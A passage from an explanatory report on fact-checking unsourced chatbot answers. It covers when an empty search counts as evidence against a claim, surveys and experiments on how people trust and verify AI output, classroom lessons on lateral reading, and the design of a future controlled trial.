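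An expert may have access to material that isn't online, such as council minutes, or may know that the question has no settled answer. For a drug dose, the reader should ask a pharmacist and not use the chatbot's figure in the meantime. The reader should consider how much harm an error could do when choosing what to check first, and should accept less doubt when the potential harm is greater.

### When finding nothing counts against a claim

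A search that finds nothing is evidence against a claim only if it would probably have found support had the claim been true. Some invented numbers show how much this matters.

Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 claims of a certain kind, of which 900 are true, so that each claim starts with a 90% chance of being true. Suppose also that a search finds support for 80% of the true claims and appears to find it for 10% of the false ones, perhaps because another website has made the same mistake. The search then finds nothing for 180 true claims and 90 false ones. Of those 270 claims, 180 are true, which is about 67%. The same calculation with probabilities is:

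P(true, given that the search found nothing) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.67

For an obscure subject, the search might find support for only 30% of the true claims. It would then find nothing for 630 true claims and 90 false ones, so about 88% of the claims without support would be true. The reader started out expecting 90% of the claims to be true, so she learns almost nothing when the search finds no support for one.

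| Chance that the claim is true before the search | After finding nothing on a well-covered subject (80% of true claims have findable support) | After finding nothing on a poorly covered subject (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 90% | 67% | 88% |
| 60% | 25% | 54% |

Finding nothing therefore counts against a claim when the reader has good reason to expect coverage. If a chatbot claims that a film won the Academy Award for best picture and no page mentions the award, the claim is almost certainly false. But a claim about a small town's bridge could be true even if no page mentions it. The University of Nevada, Reno's question about who would care enough to publish on a topic can help the reader judge how much coverage to expect, as well as find sources. If she can name the people who would have published the fact, and their website doesn't have it, she should doubt the claim more.

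She can test her estimate by searching for a similar fact that she already knows is true. If she finds rebuilding dates for the bridges in three neighbouring towns but not for this one, the missing date begins to look suspicious. If she can't find dates for any of them, the search probably wouldn't have found a true one either.

One empty search rarely justifies calling a claim false. In the example that starts at 90%, the search would have to be able to find support for 90% of true claims for an empty result to lower the chance that the claim is true to 50%. A second search helps if it covers different material. Suppose the first search covered the web and the second covers the state's archives, and each would find support for 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If the two searches miss things independently, finding nothing in the second lowers the chance from 67% to about 31%. Repeating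 the first search in slightly different words would lower it much less, because the new search would miss most of the same material.

The Kalamazoo guide's conclusion that ChatGPT invented Dr. Richard Lederer, Jim Henson's supposed drama professor, depends on this kind of inference. The quick search behind it is fairly weak evidence, since many people who taught drama in the 1950s have no web page. It would be much stronger evidence if Henson's biographers didn't mention Lederer, because they would probably include a professor who set him on his career. The story was also less likely to be true from the start because it placed Henson at a university he didn't attend. The guide's conclusion is almost certainly right, but a student who used its method for a less famous person could easily dismiss someone real.

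A claim that the reader can't confirm may still be more likely true than false. Northern Illinois University's *The Human Validator* quotes the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who thought it "undesirable to believe a proposition when there is no ground whatever" for supposing it true. If a chatbot is usually right about similar things, its answer is some ground for belief, so the reader can reasonably lean towards the claim. But to state it as fact in an essay, she needs a ground she can show to someone else.

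### Answers that look better supported than they are

Although an odd detail is a good reason to check an answer, readers shouldn't be reassured just because nothing sounds odd. They are tempted to judge an answer by how it sounds when a search finds nothing, and some guides encourage them to do this earlier in the process. Fort Lewis College tells students to investigate further if something "looks slightly off or unfamiliar". Wineburg and Ziv criticise a similar suggestion from Hal Abelson, a professor at MIT, that students should be doubtful when something "sounds fishy". They point out that students are in school because they don't yet know much, and that the errors about Lexington would sound fine to anyone who hadn't studied the battle.

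To test whether conversation itself makes information more believable, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with 1,222 people in total, reported in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*. Participants got the same information from a chatbot typing its reply, a voice assistant speaking, or a static encyclopedia entry. In both experiments, they were better at telling accurate from partly inaccurate information in the encyclopedia entry than in the voice assistant's reply. The encyclopedia entry had a clear advantage over the typing chatbot only in the second experiment.

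Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, found a similar effect for false claims. They showed 405 people four health texts in Polish, two true and two false, as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. One false text promoted urine therapy. On a scale from 1 to 5, people gave the false texts an average credibility rating of 2.17 when they appeared as articles, 2.56 as ChatGPT conversations and 2.83 as forum posts. The format made no clear difference to the ratings of the true texts. Frequent chatbot users were no better at resisting the false ones.

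The forum's high score suggests that the effect isn't specific to AI. It may not come from conversation alone either, since the forum version showed a username that implied health expertise, and only the article had a photograph. Four texts are too few to show how people judge false claims in general.

Chatbots often write as though they have evidence. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges, each made up of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. They came from one collection of chats that people had shared publicly and another that people had agreed to let researchers use. In 368,644 exchanges, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. Software detected appeals to research, reports, experts or another outside authority in 31.9% of those answers, but a written web address in only 1.33%.

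The software sometimes flagged language that didn't invoke an authority. In a small sample that Biswas and Lin checked, it was right 67% of the time. Adjusting for that would reduce the share to about 21%, still 16 times the share with a web address. The collections may also have lost some links that users saw. Perplexity normally shows its sources, yet about 40% of its answers with citation-like wording had none in the records.

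Users carried on without visibly questioning the answer in 71.3% of these exchanges. In the rest, they asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. They were somewhat more likely to question an answer that invoked an authority, so such language doesn't seem to deter them, though those answers may have contained more claims worth questioning. The features of an answer were a weak predictor of how its user would respond. A model that used only those features scored 0.551, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

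Most of the questioning came from a minority of conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five exchanges of this kind, users questioned roughly 71% or more of the answers. The records don't include link clicks or separate searches, so some people who seemed to accept an answer may have checked it in another tab. A language model sorted the users' messages, and one person reviewed a sample of the results.

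A specific appeal to authority is useful because a reader can check it. Biswas and Lin imagine a chatbot citing an agency's "official notice" that applications close on Friday. Agencies usually publish their deadlines, so if the reader can't find the notice on the agency's website, that counts heavily against the claim. "Experts believe" names nobody she can look up, so she should treat the claim as if the phrase weren't there. The University of Utah similarly tells students not to accept a confident tone in place of evidence.

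### Explanations, links and contradictions

Chatbots usually add supporting details to their answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such explanations help people spot mistakes. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, along with prepared answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Four of the eight answers each person saw were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

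| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed more with the wrong answers than the right ones in the first row because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong and gave no links, 65.3% of people who saw only the answer wanted to ask one, compared with 27.6% of those who also saw an explanation.

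Links were more useful, because they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the links undid most of the benefit when the answer was wrong. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they had opened a link and 24.2% if they hadn't. People chose whether to click, so some of that difference may reflect how careful they were.

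The links in the experiment all led to real, relevant pages. Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant links could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy. In written comments, 29 participants said they had rejected answers for having no links. That was a sensible reaction to Theta, which sometimes gave links, but a chatbot that hasn't searched the web will often be right without giving any.

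The experiment also gives some support to looking for contradictions. Theta's explanations for three of the wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, it answered yes to the question about Brazil, then put Brazil's population at around 213 million and South America's at around 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with 83.3% of the wrong answers that had consistent explanations, and still agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory ones. The comparison depends on only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

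A reader can catch an error like the one about Brazil without opening another page. Pace University tells students to look for logical inconsistencies whenever a task requires an AI tool to reason, and Northern Illinois University tells them to recompute any numbers. These checks can expose a false claim when a search has found nothing, but they can't confirm that a claim is true, because an unfounded claim can still be consistent, as the story about the eight-second attention span was.

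Kim and colleagues asked participants not to do their own searches, so the experiment measured how people react to an answer before reading laterally. In an earlier study, the researchers watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT and then try again with follow-up prompts, such as requests for sources or a step-by-step explanation. Across 47 second attempts, people's confidence rose 19 times and fell 8 times, but they changed their answer only three times. One reason they gave for feeling more confident was that ChatGPT had repeated itself. The sample was small, so the counts are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a reader can finish a long chat surer of a claim without any new evidence for it.

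### Synthesis, predictions and advice

Some of what a chatbot writes can't be confirmed by any single page. One example is the question about China and Japan that Yang and Lackie asked five chatbots. Nobody can look up whether China would have won without American help, because China had that help. A student can find out how much help the Americans sent and what historians conclude from it, and she can attribute each conclusion to the historian who argued for it. If the historians disagree, she should say so in her essay, even if the chatbot gave a single answer.

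Summaries of research have a similar problem. If a chatbot claims that most studies support frequent changes of activity in lessons, finding one study that agrees confirms very little. The teacher should look for a review whose authors explain how they searched for studies and which ones they left out. If there isn't one, she can replace the chatbot's claim with a much narrower one that she can defend, for example that two of the three studies she read supported the idea.

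A source can confirm that someone has made a prediction, but not that it will come true. Suppose the chatbot adds that the town will have to replace its bridge again by 2040. An engineer's inspection report might contain that forecast, along with the condition of the steel and the traffic the engineer expected. The reader could then attribute the forecast to the engineer and give the report's date. If she finds no such report, the prediction may be the chatbot's own and not based on any inspection. Her empty search is evidence mostly about who made the forecast, not about whether it is right, because a bridge can need replacing even if no one has predicted it.

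Advice depends partly on facts about the person receiving it. A website may confirm that a painkiller is safe for most adults, but a reader with kidney disease still needs to ask a doctor or pharmacist, who can take her other medicines into account. Kim and colleagues used only questions with a right answer, and they caution that people may rely on chatbots differently for other tasks. Their results therefore can't show whether links would protect people from bad advice as they did from wrong facts.

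When a mistake would do little harm, the reader can also try the advice. The teacher could change activities more often with one class for a few weeks, keep another class on its usual routine, and give both the same short tests before and after. Two classes are too few to show whether the advice works in general, but she would learn something about her own students that she couldn't find online.

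## How the checks are taught and whether they have been tested

Teachers can easily find ready-made lessons on checking chatbot answers, but evidence that the lessons work is much harder to find. Researchers have asked people how often they check these answers, recorded which pages they open, and taught pupils to question a chatbot. Each kind of study covers only part of what a student needs in order to check an unsourced answer.

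### Four lessons

The lesson that best fits the problem comes from iCivics, an American civic education organisation, and the Digital Inquiry Group, which grew out of the Stanford History Education Group. It is for grades 6 to 12 and suits answers that have no source because students start with the claims. According to iCivics' *Artificially Speaking*, students explain how chatbots produce information, investigate a chatbot's claims and practise lateral reading. Teachers who open an account can get the materials free through the Digital Inquiry Group's *AI Chatbot Claims*. Neither organisation publishes results with the lesson.

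The Digital Inquiry Group's more general advice still starts with the source. In the slides *Digital Literacy in an Age of AI*, Breakstone says there is "no such thing as free floating information" and asks who is behind it. That question doesn't help with an unsourced answer, so a teacher who uses both sets of materials may have to explain when students should instead ask who can confirm a claim.

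Stanford's CRAFT, a collection of classroom resources about AI, includes Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?*, a 60-minute lesson for history and social science. Students define lateral reading, use it to research a topic and judge whether AI responses are accurate. The lesson also covers how to prompt an AI tool for better information. Mah names ChatGPT and Perplexity as tools students use. Perplexity's answers usually include links to open, but ChatGPT's may not, so two classes could follow the same plan and practise quite different checks. CRAFT publishes no results with the lesson either.

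Wake Forest's assignment is narrower. Students ask a chatbot for references, look them up in Google Scholar and compare the basic details. The librarians at ZSR Library admit that the assignment is tedious for students and instructors, but say students often name it among the most meaningful lessons in the course. They also use it to steer students towards research tools such as Scite and Consensus, which search academic indexes.

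The librarians have tracked how often chatbots fabricate references, but they don't report whether students catch more errors after finishing the assignment. The students check only supplied references, so the assignment gives them no practice with answers that come without references.

Caulfield's exercise on chocolate and memory is the most detailed of the four. He treats the first part, tracing the AI answer to a study of flavanols, as a warm-up. In the main part, each student completes a prompt that asks the chatbot to evaluate the evidence for a claim, match the evidence to rebuttals in a table and rate its strength. The student has to supply the claim, which could be narrow, such as that this study shows chocolate increases recall, or broader, such as that eating chocolate improves memory. Caulfield says students can find it hard to put a claim into words, so he counts doing so as part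 of the learning.

Students then discuss their tables in pairs. One table listed the bitter taste of the flavanol dose as a possible cause of some of the effect. Caulfield would have students ask whether that summary is correct and, if so, whether sweetened chocolate would lose the benefit. The table also included a long-term study of older adults, but they took supplements, not chocolate.

He ran the exercise at Simmons and Trinity and reports that it seemed to impress many people there. That shows the exercise holds an audience's attention, but not that anyone checks better afterwards.

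Caulfield tests his techniques. When he developed SIFT, he tried out the advice to look up a website on Wikipedia with hundreds of examples, gradually shortening it until readers only had to type the site's address and the word "wikipedia" into Google. Tests like these can show that an expert finds good information with a technique, but not that a student will remember to use it a month later.

| Lesson | What students check | What students produce | Evidence of learning |
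|---|---|---|---|
| iCivics and the Digital Inquiry Group | Claims from a chatbot | An explanation of how chatbots work and an investigation of the claims | None published |
| CRAFT | AI responses on a topic | A judgement of their accuracy | None published |
| Wake Forest | References from a chatbot | A check of each reference's details | Comments in course evaluations |
| Caulfield | A news story about a study | A claim in their own words, a table made by AI and a discussion | The audience's reactions |

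### How often people say they check

Even a good lesson achieves little if students stop checking once it's over. Most adults who use chatbots say they check the output at least sometimes, but what they report depends heavily on the question they are asked.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) report a May 2025 survey of 1,000 American adults who used an AI system at least once a month. Of these, 94.7% said they checked some of the time, 3.9% said they never did and 1.4% said they always did. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* reports an online survey from the winter of 2024–25 that used mostly open questions. It had 192 respondents, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland. Of the 187 who used chatbots, 38% said they always checked, 51% said it depended on the situation and 11% said they never checked.

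The share of people who say they always check is 1.4% in one survey and 38% in the other. The samples differ, since the second survey recruited people through a university, LinkedIn and email, but the difference in questions probably matters more. Warren and colleagues asked how often people took each of seven steps, such as looking for more information online or talking to an expert, and it's much easier to say that you always check than that you always take all seven steps.

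These figures are self-reported, and there are good reasons to doubt them. In the college study of lateral reading, students said they used such strategies fairly often, but few did so when tested. Some people in the German-language survey said they always checked, then admitted they relied on AI summaries without question.

Warren and colleagues' seven steps also include asking a friend and asking the chatbot how confident it is, so someone could report checking without opening another page. The most common steps were more useful. Looking for more information online ranked highest, followed by reviewing the sources the AI gave and seeing what others had written about the topic. Comparing several chatbots and asking for a confidence rating were the least common. When asked why they checked, 58.5% said they wanted accurate information for themselves, 52.2% wanted to be sure before sharing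 it, and 38.9% said the subject was important.

Students sometimes count asking the same chatbot again as checking. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 senior computer engineering students how they spotted false answers. Of the 96 useful comments, 46% described some kind of verification. Of those, 70% described checking against something else, such as a textbook or the professor's slides. The other 30% described going back to the same model to repeat the question, ask for more detail, or ask for its sources or its confidence.

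That works out at roughly 31 comments on checking elsewhere and 13 on asking again. One student could make several comments, so the number of students may be smaller. The comments are also self-reported and don't show how often anyone checked. Running code counted as checking elsewhere, which is an excellent test for an engineer but can't be used to check a fact such as the date of a bridge.

The other 54% of comments described judging an answer by how it seemed, for example whether it was illogical, too general or lacked sources. One student said a false answer was easy to recognise "when it talks nonsense". An experiment by Warren and colleagues suggests that judging answers this way can achieve little. In June 2025, they showed 5,151 American adults one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question about a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug.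 Some of the answers were wrong, including advice to water the snake plant every day and to start labetalol at 500 milligrams twice a day instead of 100.

On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and wrong answers at 3.63. Among people who saw a confidence label, answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62. The label affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was true. One of the eight people the researchers had interviewed earlier said that if a chatbot told her it was very confident, she would assume it had double-checked and that she didn't need to.

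The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. After that, correctness had a very large effect on their trust, and the type of confidence or source marking no longer made a clear difference. Participants cared about accuracy, but most couldn't judge it well from the screen. The experiment didn't measure checking, and a screenshot has no links to open, so the results don't show how many participants would have found the mistakes with a browser.

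### What 199 people did in their browsers

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded people's browsing rather than relying on what they said about themselves. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. The researchers randomly chose three questions to have wrong answers, and the other three had right ones. One question asked which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror, and the chatbot gave either the right answer, bottlenose dolphins, or a wrong one, Asian elephants.

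Participants could send the chatbot more messages, press a button that opened Google's results for the question, or use any other site or AI tool. A browser extension recorded the addresses of the pages they visited, but not what they read or did there. Participants could see the recorded addresses and remove any of them.

Eighty-two people opened at least one ordinary web page (not an AI tool or AI summary) for every one of the six questions, 63 never opened one, and the remaining 54 did so for some questions. Checking therefore seems to be largely a personal habit. People were also about as likely to check a right answer as a wrong one. Checking everything still covers the wrong answers, but few people would do that much work for a long answer with 25 claims.

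Every chatbot answer came with working links, so none of the answers were unsourced. But the linked pages made up only 1% of the ordinary pages that people opened. Most people who checked went elsewhere, which is roughly what a reader of an unsourced answer has to do. The links may still have made some people feel they didn't need to check at all.

### Trust and chatbot literacy

People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open an ordinary web page or another AI tool, and more likely to send another message to the chatbot that had given them the answer. They did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, as one would expect if they simply agreed with it more often.

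Yazan and colleagues also measured what they call chatbot literacy by asking participants to rate their familiarity with seven terms, including "token", "hallucination" and "prompt". Participants with higher ratings were no more likely to check, but they were more likely to choose the right answer when the chatbot was wrong.

| Characteristic | Opening ordinary web pages | Accuracy when the chatbot was right | Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong |
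|---|---|---|---|
| More trust in chatbots | Less likely | Higher | Lower |
| More chatbot literacy | No clear difference | No clear difference | Higher |
| Thinking the question was hard for the chatbot | More likely | Lower | Higher |

Yazan and colleagues suggest that literacy affects how people judge the information they find, not whether they look for it. This is plausible, because someone who knows that a chatbot can produce a fluent false answer may be readier to believe a web page that contradicts it. But the literacy measure tests familiarity with vocabulary, and people who know the word "token" may differ in other ways. Younger people scored higher, for example. The result doesn't show that teaching the seven terms would make anyone more accurate.

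The result for trust has a similar problem, because the researchers measured trust and literacy after the questions. A participant who had opened other pages and found two mistakes in the chatbot's answers might well have reported less trust as a result, so checking could have lowered trust, rather than low trust leading to checking. The researchers randomly assigned right and wrong answers, but not trust or literacy, so these findings are associations.

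The number of ordinary pages people visited didn't predict whether they answered correctly. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), which compares chat with web search, also reports no evidence that more extensive checking led to more correct answers, particularly on the harder tasks. This seems to weaken the case for lateral reading, which depends on other pages being useful.

The choice of questions explains at least some of it. Yazan and colleagues wrote most of their questions about subjects on which sources conflict, and for the chatbot's wrong answer they picked the most common misleading answer in the search results. The elephant study came out in 2006, five years after the dolphin study, but it became more famous, and several sources wrongly call it the first. Someone who searched could easily find a page that agreed with the chatbot. Yazan and colleagues report that participants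 often treated one such page as enough, though the researchers didn't record what the pages contained. Neither study taught its participants to compare sources or trace a claim, so neither tested lateral reading lessons.

People who visited more AI tools and AI summaries answered more accurately overall, and Yazan and colleagues propose this as an alternative way to check. But the same person was no more accurate on questions where they visited more AI sources than usual, so the advantage may come from the kind of person who uses several AI tools rather than from the extra visits. When the chatbot was wrong, visiting more AI sources made no clear difference.

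In the same experiment, half the participants saw a neutral chatbot and half saw a warm one that used emojis and called each question amazing. People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often, but its warmth made no clear difference to whether they checked.

Participants probably checked more than they would in everyday life, because they knew that the extension was recording them, earned a small reward for accuracy and had a search button in front of them. Most people who began the survey gave up after reading that they would have to install the extension, and those who stayed may be unusual. Participants' later explanations of how they had decided what to believe were an unreliable guide to what they had done. Only 33 described checking every answer, although 82 had opened an ordinary page for every question.

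### Two studies in classrooms

A French trial comes closer to testing a lesson. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15, in grades 8 and 9 at one school. Seventy-six of them attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work, why they make mistakes, and how to write a prompt and judge the response. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. The other 40 solved problems from the same pool without attending the workshop.

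Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace. Half of the prompts left out important information and usually led to a poor answer, but nobody told the pupils this.

| Behaviour | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used an incomplete prompt as suggested | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Used a complete prompt as suggested | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

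The clearest difference, in the last row, is that pupils from the workshop were about twice as likely to ask the chatbot something else after using a bad prompt. Their judgements of whether an answer was correct also depended more on the quality of the prompt, and their final scores were modestly higher. The difference in the second row could easily be due to chance.

The groups may have differed from the start, because classes were assigned to the workshop according to the school's timetable. The researchers left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but were absent for the test, and 19 who didn't finish. If the absent pupils were weaker or less interested, the workshop would look more effective than it was. A test after two days also can't show whether the effect lasts.

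The trial is useful for teachers because it measured what pupils did. Their questionnaire answers about AI and their own thinking didn't reliably predict what they did or how well they scored. But the trial covers only the beginning of checking an unsourced answer. The pupils learned to notice that an answer was inadequate and to ask again in the same chat. Clerc and colleagues explicitly excluded checking facts against outside sources from the study, so a pupil could do everything the workshop taught and still accept a complete, well-written answer with the wrong date in it.

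The second classroom study, *Discussing Credibility and Corroboration* (2026) in the *American Educational Research Journal*, looks at how students reason about digital sources and claims during lessons on lateral reading itself. A student can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, such as trusting whichever page she opened first, so reasoning is worth studying separately from scores. Corroboration is the part that matters for an unsourced answer, but the article discusses lateral reading as a way to detect misinformation and identify credible sources, so it bears on chatbot answers only indirectly. A study of students' reasoning also can't replace a comparison with students who weren't taught lateral reading.

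### The trial that seems to be missing

A limited search of one preprint collection found no controlled trial that teaches students lateral reading and then tests them on chatbot answers. Such a trial may exist in education or medical journals, which the search didn't cover. Evidence on teaching lateral reading for websites is much easier to find. Breakstone counts 14 studies of his group's lessons, with about 10,000 participants in six countries. The MIT study of AI-assisted checking used a chatbot, but it didn't teach lateral reading and had no comparison group.

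A good trial would compare classes that learn to check claims from unsourced answers with at least two other groups, one taught ordinary SIFT lessons with websites and one following the usual curriculum. The website group matters because nobody knows whether SIFT needs changing for AI. Caulfield spent about two years telling people who asked for an AI version that SIFT was already enough, then changed his mind in October 2024. If students who had practised only on websites did just as well with chatbot answers, that would support his earlier view. A fourth group could learn how chatbots work without practising searches, which would test whether the link between literacy and accuracy in the browser experiment is causal.

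Researchers should assign classes to the groups at random, ideally with each teacher taking classes in more than one group. This would take many classes. Suppose untaught students judge a claim correctly 50% of the time, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. If they assigned students individually and gave each one a single claim, they would need about 385 students in each group. But classmates tend to resemble one another, so 25 students in one class provide less information than 25 from different classes. If a tenth of the variation lies between classes, the researchers have to multiply their number by

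1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4

Each group would therefore need about 1,300 students, or just over 50 classes. Testing each student on several claims would reduce that number somewhat, but a trial the size of the French one would still be far too small. A first trial could save money by comparing only two groups, one taking the new lessons and one following the usual curriculum.

The test answers should have no links or references, and everyone should see the same saved text, since a live chatbot might answer each student differently. About half of the claims should be true. Otherwise, general suspicion could look like skill, as these invented results show.

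| Students | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts when half the claims are true | Correct verdicts when all the claims are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lessons | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| After lessons that only make them suspicious | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| After lessons that make them better at checking | 80% | 30% | 75% | 70% |

In the second row, students reject more claims, both true and false, and are no better at telling them apart. A test with only false claims would show this as an improvement of 20 percentage points. This is a realistic risk because some lessons about websites have made younger pupils more sceptical of accurate news as well.

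The false claims should include invented details, such as a professor who never existed, as well as real events with the wrong date. They shouldn't be famous errors that fact-checkers have already covered, because students could find the verdict at the top of their search results. A few claims should have no evidence either way that students could find, so that researchers can see whether students will write "not found". Those claims would need their own score, because students couldn't justify answering either "true" or "false".

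The trial should also record which pages students open and how long they take. Page records would show whether a student read an independent source or stopped at Google's AI summary. Time matters because students can rarely check everything, and a method that improves accuracy only when they have an hour to spare would be of little use for homework. Researchers could give students a long answer and 15 minutes to settle a question with it, which is probably enough time to check three or four claims. They could then see whether the lessons help students choose the claims their conclusion depends on.

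Finally, students should take a second test with new answers several months later. In a summary of earlier research, Churina and colleagues note that the benefits of teaching information literacy fade without reinforcement. Researchers would have to try hard to retest every student, because those who return may be the keenest. With permission from the school and parents, a teacher could include the second test in an ordinary assignment by handing out an unsourced answer as background reading without telling students to check it.
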